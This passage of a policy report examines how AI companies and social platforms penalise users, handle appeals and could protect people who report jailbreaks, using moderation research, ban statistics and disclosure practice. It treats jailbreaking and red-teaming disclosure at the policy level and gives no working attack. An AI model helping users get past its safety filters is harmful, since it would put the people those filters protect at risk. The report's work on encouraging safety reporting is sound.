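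How long a strike lasts affects when people report. A user with two strikes might wait to report a jailbreak until one of them expired, which would take at most 90 days on YouTube. Strikes on Facebook and Instagram last a year, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation at Meta, the platforms' parent company. A dangerous flaw could stay unfixed for months during such a wait.

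### What warnings and explanations change

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, in *Short of Suspension*, tested whether warning people that they could lose their accounts changes their behavior. In the summer of 2020 they identified 27 users whom Twitter had just suspended and 4,327 of their followers who regularly used hateful words themselves. They randomly assigned the followers to receive one of six warnings or none. The warnings were public tweets, sent from small accounts the researchers had created, that told recipients someone they followed had lost their account.

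Hateful tweets made up about 7 percent of what these people posted before the experiment. A warning lowered that share by 0.7 percentage points over the following week, a reduction of about 10 percent. The researchers did not find a longer-term effect.

The two tweets that stressed what people would lose if suspended worked least well, and the researchers could not distinguish either one's effect from zero. They had also expected people with more invested in their accounts to respond more strongly, but found no such difference. They suggest that the warnings may have made people think about their language rather than frightened them.

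If so, an AI company could stop threatening permanent bans in most of its warnings without losing much deterrence. The experiment supports this only modestly, because the differences between the messages were small and a tweet from a stranger is much less alarming than an email from the company that controls the account. Someone who insults people out of habit may also respond differently from someone who has spent all evening trying to jailbreak a model.

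A warning is more useful if the person understands what they did wrong, but people often don't. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 907 Reddit users, taken a few hours after moderators had removed their posts. Thirty-seven percent didn't understand why their post was removed, and only 18 percent accepted that the removal was appropriate. People who received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again.

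Explanations also seem to reduce repeat violations. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that giving users an explanation reduced the odds that moderators would remove their later posts. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) reports on a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 Reddit users and more than 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after a removal, and improved more when moderators gave a reason or pointed to the guidelines.

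*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 through 2025. Detailed explanations and addressing the user directly were linked to less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. Resistance here means that moderators keep having to remove the person's posts. The pattern is inconsistent, since only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances tested remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

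Zhou and colleagues also looked for self-censorship, which they defined as a drop in posting of at least about 84 percent. Messages from shared moderation team accounts were linked to the most self-censorship, and messages from bots to the least. This evidence is observational, and teams may handle different cases from bots. Still, an AI company that signs its notices as an unidentified "safety team" might want to test whether users react better to a different sender.

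Other users can also learn from an explanation if they see it. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared Reddit users who had commented in a thread containing a public explanation of a removal with similar users who hadn't. The first group later posted more, though the quality of their posts didn't significantly improve. The researchers couldn't tell who had read the explanations, but these apparently didn't discourage people from posting.

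AI users chat in private, so they rarely see how a company handles other people's violations. An AI company could publish anonymized examples of violations and what it did about them. A hobbyist could then check whether anyone had lost an account for reporting a jailbreak.

These studies all measure later posts, repeat violations or attitudes. None of the researchers counted complaints about bad moderation, so the results don't show whether milder penalties lead to more safety reports. Most of the studies count a user who never breaks the rules again as a success, even if that user has decided never to mention another broken filter.

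### Training in place of a strike

Meta lets people erase a first strike by completing a short course about the rule they broke. They can do this once in 12 months, but not for the most severe violations. The notice lets them choose between appealing the decision and removing the warning. In the three months to April 10, 2025, more than 2.6 million Facebook users started the course and over 2.1 million completed it, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025).

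Someone who has done nothing wrong may prefer the course to an appeal because it is sure to clear their record. Meta would then not receive a complaint about the false positive. But Meta asks people who take the course to fill in a survey about what happened, and more than 80 percent of the Facebook users who started the course filled it in. Nearly half of the respondents said they hadn't known the rule, and over 35 percent chose "You misunderstood my post".

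Those percentages imply that more than 700,000 Facebook users told Meta in three months that it had misread their posts. Many were probably making excuses, but Meta could have reviewers check a random sample of these posts to estimate how often it had punished people by mistake, and few penalties give a platform this much information about its own errors.

An AI company could add "I was testing whether your filter would stop this" to the answers in such a survey. This would give the hobbyist an easy way to report a false negative when they had little left to hide, because the company already knew about the violation.

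YouTube offers a similar course. If a creator completes it and doesn't break the same rule for 90 days, the warning disappears. Before YouTube introduced the course, creators got a single warning that stayed on their channel for life. Even then, more than 80 percent of creators who received a warning never violated the policies again, according to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*.

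In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023) gives a similar figure for Meta: nearly 80 percent of users with few strikes don't break the rules again in the next 60 days. Neither figure shows that warnings work, because neither company says how many people would have stopped anyway. The companies may also have missed some repeat violations. Social Media Today reports Meta's view that creators who take the training are less likely to break the same rule again, but creators who volunteer may be more careful to begin with.

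The figures are better evidence against banning everyone after one offense. If 80 percent of first-time violators wouldn't do it again, four of every five people banned under such a policy would have followed the rules from then on. The share may be lower among people who jailbreak an AI model, since that usually takes some effort, whereas Bickert's example of a violation on Facebook is a person who jokes about being on the way to kidnap a friend when they are going out to dinner.

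### Suspensions that end

A timed suspension is harsher than a warning, and a platform can use it too soon. Facebook used to quickly impose long penalties, such as 30-day blocks on posting. Bickert, then Meta's vice president of content policy, writes that these blocks frustrated well-intentioned people and did little to help them understand the rules. They also made it harder for Meta to spot trends in violations, and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer.

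Someone who can't post can't break the rules, so a persistent offender might spend most of the year blocked and take a long time to collect enough strikes for removal. In 2023 Meta therefore began giving more warnings and explanations, and typically waiting until the seventh violation to restrict an account. It expected to detect persistent offenders sooner and didn't expect the change to materially affect how much harmful content people saw. Meta published no before-and-after figures, and it benefits commercially when more people can post, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

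An AI company that suspends someone loses information in the same way. It can't see whether the person would behave differently now. It also stops hearing from them about the service's mistakes, unless they can still reach the feedback tools.

The Oversight Board proposed a way around this problem in its first case about permanently disabling an account. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025 after its owner posted two images of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face, among other violations. The board upheld the ban in June 2026 because the threats were so severe.

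Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but this only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. Instagram had no penalty between a ban on live video and a permanent ban. The board doubted that a live-video ban would do much to change what someone puts in ordinary posts, and suggested making accounts read-only for a set period instead. It also thought that a long but temporary suspension might sometimes be a proportionate response to a very serious violation, if there were mitigating factors.

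Read-only mode would suit AI services well. A suspended user could open old conversations, export their work and click thumbs-down on an answer, but couldn't send the model anything new. The company would keep the benefit of the suspension and still receive reports about failures the user had already seen.

The case also shows how little a strict penalty achieves if nobody reads the reports that should trigger it. Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The board pointed out that the delay hurt the account's owner as well, because faster penalties might have given him more chances to correct his behavior. (Ten restrictions hadn't persuaded him, so it is doubtful that he would have taken them.)

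The board also found contradictions in Meta's published rules. One page set the threshold for a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes, and another set it at ten. The board made no formal recommendations to Meta because the case was a pilot, but its principles for social media companies include publishing the threshold for each penalty and giving people a dashboard of their past violations. A dashboard would at least show someone with a jailbreak to report how close they were to losing their account.

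### Coming back after a ban

Some platforms let people return even after a ban that was meant to be permanent. In October 2025 YouTube began a pilot program that lets creators apply for a new channel one year after it terminated their old one (*Second chances on YouTube*). YouTube considers how severe or persistent their violations were and whether they might still harm other people, for example by endangering children. The program excludes creators whose channels were terminated for copyright infringement.

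Unlike a creator who appeals, someone who applies to return doesn't have to argue that YouTube got the decision wrong. They don't get their old channel or subscribers back, but they may re-upload old videos that follow the rules. YouTube is rolling the program out gradually and warns on its help page that some eligible people may not see the option yet.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have an older custom called the "standard offer". An editor banned by the community can ask to return after staying away for six months without using other accounts to get around the ban. They have to promise to avoid the behavior that got them banned, and they shouldn't give people new reasons to object. Other editors then discuss the request and can refuse it, since the offer is not a right. No figures accompany it on how many returning editors cause trouble again.

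A banned editor learns exactly what they must do to return, and the community has six months to see whether they can follow a simple rule. Banned editors can often still write on their own discussion page, so they may still be able to point out mistakes. YouTube's terminated creators can appeal during the year, but the company doesn't describe any special way for them to report other problems.

A conditional return also gives people a reason not to evade a ban. Someone who can return after six months could lose that chance by opening a second account, while someone who can never return has little more to lose.

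For the freelance programmer, a guaranteed return after a year would reduce the loss from $20,000 to about $2,300. That is still enough to discourage a report, and YouTube doesn't guarantee a return. Conditional return is a useful last resort, but a company that wants more reports should avoid banning users who report safety failures.

### The case for permanent bans

Some people should lose access immediately and permanently. A company has no good reason to restore access to someone who used its AI service to make child sexual abuse material, even if they complete a training course. YouTube and Meta both remove accounts immediately for severe violations. When Meta relaxed the rest of its penalty system in 2023, it kept immediate removal for the worst cases of child exploitation, terrorism and human trafficking.

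The argument is just as strong for someone developing a weapon that could kill thousands of people. One good answer might be enough, and the company can't take it back. A 30-day suspension would only delay the project by a month.

Organized fraud is a different problem because a criminal group can use hundreds of accounts. If every account gets a warning before a penalty, a group with 500 accounts can commit 500 violations without being penalized. The company has to treat the group as one offender and close all the accounts it can link to the group.

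There are also people who would use a second chance to do harm. Suppose that restoring someone's access is worth V if they behave, and costs H if they cause harm again. If the chance that they do so is p, restoring access is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × V > p × H

In an invented example, V is $1,000, including the value of any reports the user might send. If p is 20 percent, restoring access is worthwhile as long as the harm is below $4,000. The harm could plausibly be that low for someone who got the model to write a rude poem. If the harm would be $10 million, p has to be below about 1 in 10,000, and no company can be that sure about a stranger who has already asked for help with a serious crime.

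But an accusation of serious wrongdoing can be mistaken. The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments on its case, many from people who said Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Nobody has verified these complaints, and people with a grievance are more likely to write in. Still, a company can cut off access at once and wait for a human reviewer to confirm the violation before making the ban permanent. This protects potential victims in the meantime and gives a parent whose harmless family photo triggered a filter a chance of getting the account back.

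### Tumbler Ridge

A permanent ban also protects people only if it keeps the offender away, and the company may have to do more than close an account. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company banned the account after human review but didn't alert the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that the company hadn't found the "credible and imminent planning" it then required before contacting them.

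On February 10, 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had a system for finding banned users who came back, but it discovered her second ChatGPT account only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI then gave the account to the police.

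Survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's investigators recommended contacting the police and that its global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations or political considerations influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized to the community for not alerting the police.

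The ban ended one account's access to ChatGPT but didn't address the danger the user posed to other people, and it may have made the case look closed. OpenAI knew in June that someone had used its service in a worrying way. After the ban, the user moved to another account that OpenAI didn't know about, so it was no longer watching the conversations that might have shown whether the danger was growing.

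This doesn't mean OpenAI should have let her keep the first account. A 30-day suspension would have been no safer, and nobody knows whether a call to the police would have prevented the killings. But a company that bans someone for apparently planning violence has to decide separately whether to warn the police, and keep checking whether the person has come back. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible and would now refer the same account to them. She also promised better detection of repeat offenders.

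The case offers little support for threatening ordinary users with permanent bans. OpenAI's own system found the first account, but everything that was supposed to happen next failed. A harsher penalty for hobbyists who test the filters would not have prevented those failures.

### Which violations suit probation

A company could reserve permanent bans for conduct too dangerous to risk again, and use temporary penalties for the rest. The division below is this report's own proposal, based on the platforms' experience, and nobody has tested it on AI users.

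| What the user did | First response | Way back | How they can still report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried one jailbreak on a harmless topic | A block and an explanation | No penalty to remove | All the usual routes |
| Kept jailbreaking with no sign of a harmful purpose | A warning, with optional training | The warning expires after 90 days without a violation | All the usual routes |
| Continued after a warning, or wrote a threat that might be fiction | A suspension of 7 to 30 days in read-only mode | Access returns automatically, followed by 90 days of probation | Thumbs-down on old chats, or a report form |
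| Made child sexual abuse material, worked seriously on a weapon of mass killing, ran an organized fraud or credibly planned to hurt someone | Immediate loss of access, then a permanent ban if a human reviewer confirms the violation | Only if the company finds that it made a mistake | A report form that doesn't require an active account |

To put someone in the last row, the reviewer needs evidence of what the person was trying to do, not just the topic of their question. If a threat might be part of a short story, the reviewer should look at it before the suspension ends, because the threat may be real.

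Probation also gives users a reason not to report safety failures. Suppose the freelance programmer is 60 days into a 90-day probation and accidentally gets past a filter. If any new violation means a ban, the safest choice is to say nothing. They might report it a month later, when the probation is over, or they might have forgotten it by then.

The company can fix this by not counting the conduct described in a good-faith report as a new violation. The report also shouldn't restart the 90 days or lengthen a suspension. To keep people from using the exemption as permission to misuse the model, the company could require that the user:

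1. Sent the report before the company contacted them about the same conduct.
2. Included enough detail to reproduce the failure.
3. Stopped testing once it was clear that the safeguard had failed.
4. Didn't use the dangerous answer or share it with anyone except the company.

The company can check the first three conditions against its own records, which makes the exemption more predictable than one that depends on its opinion of the user's motives. The exemption shouldn't cover producing child sexual abuse material to test a filter. Someone who finds such a failure by accident should be able to describe it without making or sending more of the material.

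The hobbyist who tried a jailbreak on several dangerous topics might not meet the third condition. If the company still wants to hear from people like this, it could count all the extra tests as one minor violation and send a warning. The hobbyist would have a reason to stop sooner next time, but wouldn't lose the account for coming forward.

Someone might also report every successful jailbreak as insurance against punishment. To prevent this, the exemption could end for each flaw once the company confirms it has received the report. Anyone who kept using the same jailbreak after that would be breaking the rules like any other user. The company would also have to keep its automated filters from treating a jailbreak pasted into the report form as another attack, or it might suspend people for reporting a flaw as instructed.

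## Appeals and what their figures reveal

Appeals can restore accounts to people the company wrongly punished and reveal errors in its enforcement. To identify those errors, the company needs labeled examples, meaning past cases paired with the right answer. If a reviewer lifts a ban on a novelist whose poisoning scene looked like a real plan, the company can use the conversation, the classifier's verdict and the correct verdict in retraining.

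Appeals supply labeled examples only of false positives, because nobody appeals when a filter lets them through. A company that learned from appeals alone would keep loosening its filters, so it has to learn about missed harms from other sources, such as user reports. Those reports don't always get an answer. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which the campaign group posed as a 13-year-old girl and reported harmful content through OpenAI's form for EU users.

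### Where an appeal can fail

To write a good appeal, a banned user needs to know what they supposedly did. OpenAI's help page says the ban notice gives the reason, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that the company "may notify you with details and reasons". A stated reason can also be hard to rebut. 凤凰网科技's *ChatGPT突现封号风波，200美元Pro用户也遭殃* (2026) describes a subscriber whose account OpenAI closed in November over a suspected link to another account it had closed earlier. The subscriber said they had never used a second account, which is difficult to prove.

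The user then has to find the appeal form. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, someone who had used Codex to write commands for moving a server said OpenAI's notice had no appeal link or form. OpenAI has a public appeal form, and its staff direct people to it on the developer forum, but a user who doesn't think of asking there may give up.

Someone also has to review the case properly. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, a subscriber of three years complained that every appeal had brought only an automated reply upholding the decision. The subscriber with the supposed second account was refused in about an hour. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. The subscribers' accounts and OpenAI's statement can both be true, since a person can check a case in a few minutes and send a standard reply.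 But the user can't tell whether a person reviewed the appeal, and a standard reply doesn't explain what evidence might change the decision.

According to the same OpenAI report, human agents typically find the violations that lead to a termination through manual review. OpenAI didn't say that a different agent has to decide the appeal, and a second review by the same agent would be of little value.

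Even a successful appeal may not restore the account. In a thread called *Account Deactivated*, a user with more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT described losing access on July 9, 2026 and appealing the same day. OpenAI replied that it had made an error and would restore the account. Two days later it wrote that it was upholding its decision "to issue a warning" and would consider no more appeals. The account remained closed throughout. If the user's story is accurate, OpenAI's records could show both a reversed ban and an upheld warning for a closed account, and an engineer couldn't rely on either entry.

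In the last failure, which the user doesn't see, a reviewer restores the novelist's account and closes the ticket but never tells the people who maintain the classifier. The novelist is satisfied, but the classifier goes on to wrongly flag other novelists. To prevent this, the reviewer has to record which classifier or signal led to the ban and why it was wrong.

A wrongly rejected appeal is worse for the classifier than a forgotten one, because retraining on it reinforces the classifier's mistake. In the OpenAI forum thread *Account Deactivated*, rvarella asked why the company was denying appeals without explanation when a bug had closed people's accounts the week before. The reply confirmed that a known issue had incorrectly deactivated some accounts, but it didn't address whether reviewers had rejected appeals from those users. If they had, OpenAI would have labeled the effects of its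 own bug as user misconduct.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The earliest figures in the table cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals |
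|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

An overturn rate is the share of decided appeals that succeed, but Anthropic doesn't publish how many appeals it has decided. If 50,000 of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June 2026, the overturn rate was about 12 percent rather than 10.6 percent.

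Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people. Its reviewers may have become more careful or more forgiving, or a single faulty filter may have caused thousands of bans that they reversed together. A higher overturn rate isn't necessarily bad, because a company that rejected every appeal would have a rate of zero.

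A change in what counts as a ban is a less convincing explanation. In the edition covering early 2025, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy. The next edition, by Anthropic (2026), also mentioned its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, but still only 3.3 percent of appeals succeeded in that period. Bans for using Claude in an unsupported country could have become much more common afterwards, but Anthropic (2026) does not break down the 11.4 million by reason.

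### How many bans were mistakes

The number of wrongful bans depends on two things that Anthropic doesn't publish. Let O be the number of bans it overturned, a the share of wrongly banned users who appealed, and s the share of their appeals that succeeded. If every overturned ban really was a mistake, the number of wrongful bans is

W = O / (a × s)

O is 42,000 for early 2026. The values of a and s below are assumptions, except for 3.5 percent, which is the appeal rate for all banned accounts.

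| Wrongly banned users who appealed | Their appeals that succeeded | Wrongful bans |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 |
| 20% | 80% | About 260,000 |
| 3.5% | 100% | About 1.2 million |
| 3.5% | 50% | About 2.4 million |

If only the overturned bans were wrongful, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or about 0.4 percent of all bans. If accounts whose owners didn't appeal were just as likely to be innocent as those whose owners did, there were 1.2 million, or 10.6 percent. The true number could fall outside this range.

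The estimate of 1.2 million wrongful bans is probably too high, because someone who creates thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal when one is banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes illicit distillation, in which people use Claude's answers to train another model, among the operations it disrupted. People doing this have reason to spread their requests over many accounts. If 10 million of the banned accounts were fakes that nobody appealed, the 398,000 appeals came from the other 1.4 million accounts. Applying the 10.6 percent only to those accounts gives about 148,000 wrongful bans.

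Some violators are real customers, though. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic may not have banned all of them, but some violators clearly pay a lot for Claude and have a reason to appeal.

The true number could also exceed 1.2 million if wrongly banned people appeal less often than average. An innocent casual user might switch to ChatGPT instead of appealing, while someone who resells access to Claude might use a script to appeal every ban. Mistaken rejections would raise the number further. If reviewers reject half of the valid appeals they receive, any estimate that ignores this has to double.

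Even the 42,000 isn't a firm minimum. Anthropic may have forgiven some people who did break a rule, and others may have fooled a reviewer. Some appeals may also concern bans from 2025, since Anthropic doesn't say whether it matches appeals to bans from the same period. People banned in late June may be missing from the count because they appealed in July.

### A random audit

Anthropic could answer the question by reviewing a random sample of bans. It would draw 1,000 of the 11.4 million banned accounts and mix them with accounts in good standing. Two reviewers would judge each account separately, without knowing whether Anthropic had banned it, and a third would settle any disagreements. Including accounts in good standing would keep the reviewers from assuming that every account broke the rules. The reviewers may also find harmful accounts that Anthropic missed.

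If only 42,000 bans were wrong, the reviewers should find about four mistakes among the 1,000. If 1.2 million were wrong, they should find about 105. If they find 50, the best estimate is 570,000 wrongful bans, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 420,000 to 720,000. That range is wide, but it is far narrower than any the appeals can provide, and it doesn't depend on who had the patience or nerve to appeal.

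Most accounts in a simple random sample might be fake, so Anthropic should also take separate samples of paying customers and of people banned for each main reason. The mistake rate could be 1 percent overall but 20 percent among biologists.

Reviewers would sometimes be unable to tell from a conversation who was asking or why, as with the snake-venom question. They should be able to answer "can't tell", and Anthropic could ask some of the users in those cases for an explanation. The audit would also require people to read private conversations, some of them written by innocent users, so it should use only as many as it needs for a statistically reliable result.

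OpenAI's report for 2024 describes something similar to an audit, in which human raters periodically check its automated systems for accuracy and internal experts regularly review the work of its human agents. OpenAI published no error rate for bans. It did report that a new moderation model scored 42 percent better on an internal test, but that figure measures how well the model recognizes harmful content, not how many people wrongly lost their accounts.

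### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users rights when an online service removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Article 17 requires the service to provide a statement of reasons that tells the user how to contest the decision. Article 20 also requires online platforms to run a free internal complaints system and bars them from deciding complaints by automation alone. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that platforms must review contested decisions promptly.

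Article 21 adds independent dispute bodies, which national regulators certify. Freshfields' *DSA decoded #8* (2025) describes them as separate from a platform's own complaints process. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, explain that platforms pay for the proceedings and must engage in good faith, but don't have to follow the decisions. They argue that platforms could use well-reasoned decisions to adjust the thresholds of automated filters and to train moderators. Some of them work for User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, and so have an interest in the system's success, but appeals should correct safeguards in these ways.

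Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning. Platforms must similarly stop processing complaints for a while from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. A pause in processing complaints is a much milder threat than OpenAI's warning about misuse of its complaints process, which doesn't rule out a ban.

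In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard counted about 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed for unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them and decided about 7 million complaints in the same period, which is more than one suspension for every five complaints. The platforms suspended people only 438 times for unfounded reports about other users' content.

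### Which AI services the Act covers

The rules on internal complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which store what users post and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an AI model doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic writes in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, but doesn't list them in the overview.

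OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers more of its services, namely ChatGPT, its search feature, the catalog of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI writes that users may contest "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Someone whose GPT OpenAI removed from the catalog probably has a stronger claim to this right than someone banned over a private chat.

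On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, which subjects it to stricter supervision (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) describe the resulting obligations as the Act's most stringent and expect many questions about them to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

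The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. ChatGPT's search feature alone averaged about 185.6 million monthly users there in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

The designation doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user access to a dispute body, because the Act treats search engines and online platforms as different kinds of service. Large search engines must assess and reduce the risks they create for society and pay for independent audits. An auditor could ask how often OpenAI bans people by mistake, but it's not yet known whether one will.

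### What the dispute bodies find

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) has the most recent figures on suspended accounts. The center handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest, but not AI services. By March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 requests to review suspensions, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. It was able to examine the evidence and decide fewer than 150 of those cases, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35 percent of them.

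In nearly all the other suspension cases the center decided, the user won by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms said they couldn't find it, and others sent something of little use, such as the user's profile description. The 35 percent may well be too low for suspensions in general, because a platform can more easily produce evidence when the violation is obvious.

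Default decisions also make the dispute bodies' overall results look more damning than they are. Appeals Centre Europe decided about 88 percent of all its cases for the user, but only 59 percent of those where it saw the content. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases. But in disputes over restricted content that the platform was supposed to supply, 66 percent of User Rights' decisions rested on missing information. Missing evidence probably explains much of the 85.5 percent loss rate that Maynard found for platforms in outside disputes, though Maynard wondered whether stronger cases were reaching that stage.

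An AI company could run into the same difficulty. Anthropic told one banned user that it had detected "a large number of signals". An outside reviewer would need to see those signals to judge the ban, because a single conversation might contain nothing wrong.

Winning an appeal doesn't always help, either. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case. User Rights found that TikTok handled content in line with its recommendations in almost 90 percent of cases, compared with about 13 percent for Meta's platforms. Some platforms do reverse decisions early, however. User Rights sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start of a case, and platforms reversed their own decisions at that stage in 35.8 percent of its completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another.

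### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI publishes less than Anthropic about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for data other than content in the first half of 2026, but gives no worldwide totals for bans, appeals or overturns. Outsiders therefore can't calculate even a rough range for wrongful ChatGPT bans. OpenAI reports separately on moderation in the EU, but it counts warnings as suspensions, so those figures don't show how many people lost access.

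The EU figures that Maynard collected for Google cover its older services, with no entry for Gemini. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the decisions that users contested, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3 percent. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose how many succeeded.

Anthropic's overturn rate of 10.6 percent looks low compared with most figures from online platforms. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally over two years. In late 2025, Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42 percent of appeals from the site's EU users, or 47 percent excluding duplicates. But most of these complaints probably concerned single posts or products, and restoring a shop's listing after it corrects the description isn't comparable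 to restoring a person's access to Claude. A low overturn rate can also mean either that the bans were accurate or that reviewers were unwilling to reverse mistaken ones.

### Appeals by people who did break a rule

For the freelance programmer, a 10.6 percent chance of getting the account back after a month would reduce the cost of a ban from $20,000 to about $17,900. An innocent person presumably has a better chance than 10.6 percent, while the hobbyist probably has a worse one, because a ban for jailbreaking is correct under the rules. A reviewer who considers only whether the hobbyist broke a rule will reject the appeal, however useful the report was.

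An AI company could instead let reviewers lift a penalty because the user had reported the flaw. It could also publish the overturn rate for people who sent a safety report shortly before their ban. The hobbyist would then have some idea how others who came forward had fared, but would still have to send the report first and hope for a lenient reviewer.

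## Safe harbors for people who test AI systems

A safe harbor is a published promise not to sue or sanction people whose testing and reporting meet stated conditions. Software companies have made these promises to security researchers for years, and AI companies have copied parts of them. If an AI company promised not to close accounts over honest reports, a hobbyist who reported a safety failure wouldn't need a lenient reviewer to keep their account. But most safe harbors deal with lawsuits, and someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is much more likely to lose an account than to end up in court.

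### How coordinated disclosure works

Safe harbors usually accompany coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which an outsider privately tells a company about a flaw and the two agree on when to make it public. Suppose a researcher finds that customers of an online shop can read each other's orders by changing a number in a web address. Disclosure then takes four steps.

1. The researcher reports the flaw to the shop privately, with enough detail to reproduce it.
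2. The shop acknowledges the report, so the researcher knows that someone has seen it.
3. The shop confirms that the flaw is real, fixes it and tells the researcher.
4. The researcher publishes the finding after an agreed delay, usually 90 days.

Delaying publication keeps criminals from learning about a flaw before a company can fix it, and a deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* commits the company to acknowledging reports within three business days but sets no deadline for publication. Researchers have to wait for Anthropic's written notice before they publish, even though Anthropic says it fully supports their right to do so.

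Some flaws affect many companies at once. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center, part of a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of flaws, arranged fixes with every company affected and then published advisories. No single company can suppress a finding that goes through the center. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who have reported AI jailbreaks, call for something similar for AI.

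### From lawsuits to safe harbors

Security researchers had good reason to fear the companies they were trying to help. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization, and companies have used it against researchers. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around the technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. It hampered security research so much that researchers sought and won an exemption, according to a blog post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech center at Columbia University.

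In 2022, after years of lobbying by security professionals, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The department's definition covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. They must also avoid harming anyone and use what they learn primarily to make such systems safer.

The policy limits only criminal charges, so a company can still sue. It is also unclear how much AI research the policy covers. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty platform HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, a prosecutor might not consider it a security flaw when a chatbot explains how to poison someone, even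 though it is a safety failure.

Companies can themselves remove the threat of a civil suit by declaring good-faith research authorized. GitHub, which hosts software projects, tells researchers that it doesn't want them to fear legal consequences for trying to follow its bug bounty policy, but warns that it can't make promises for anyone else.

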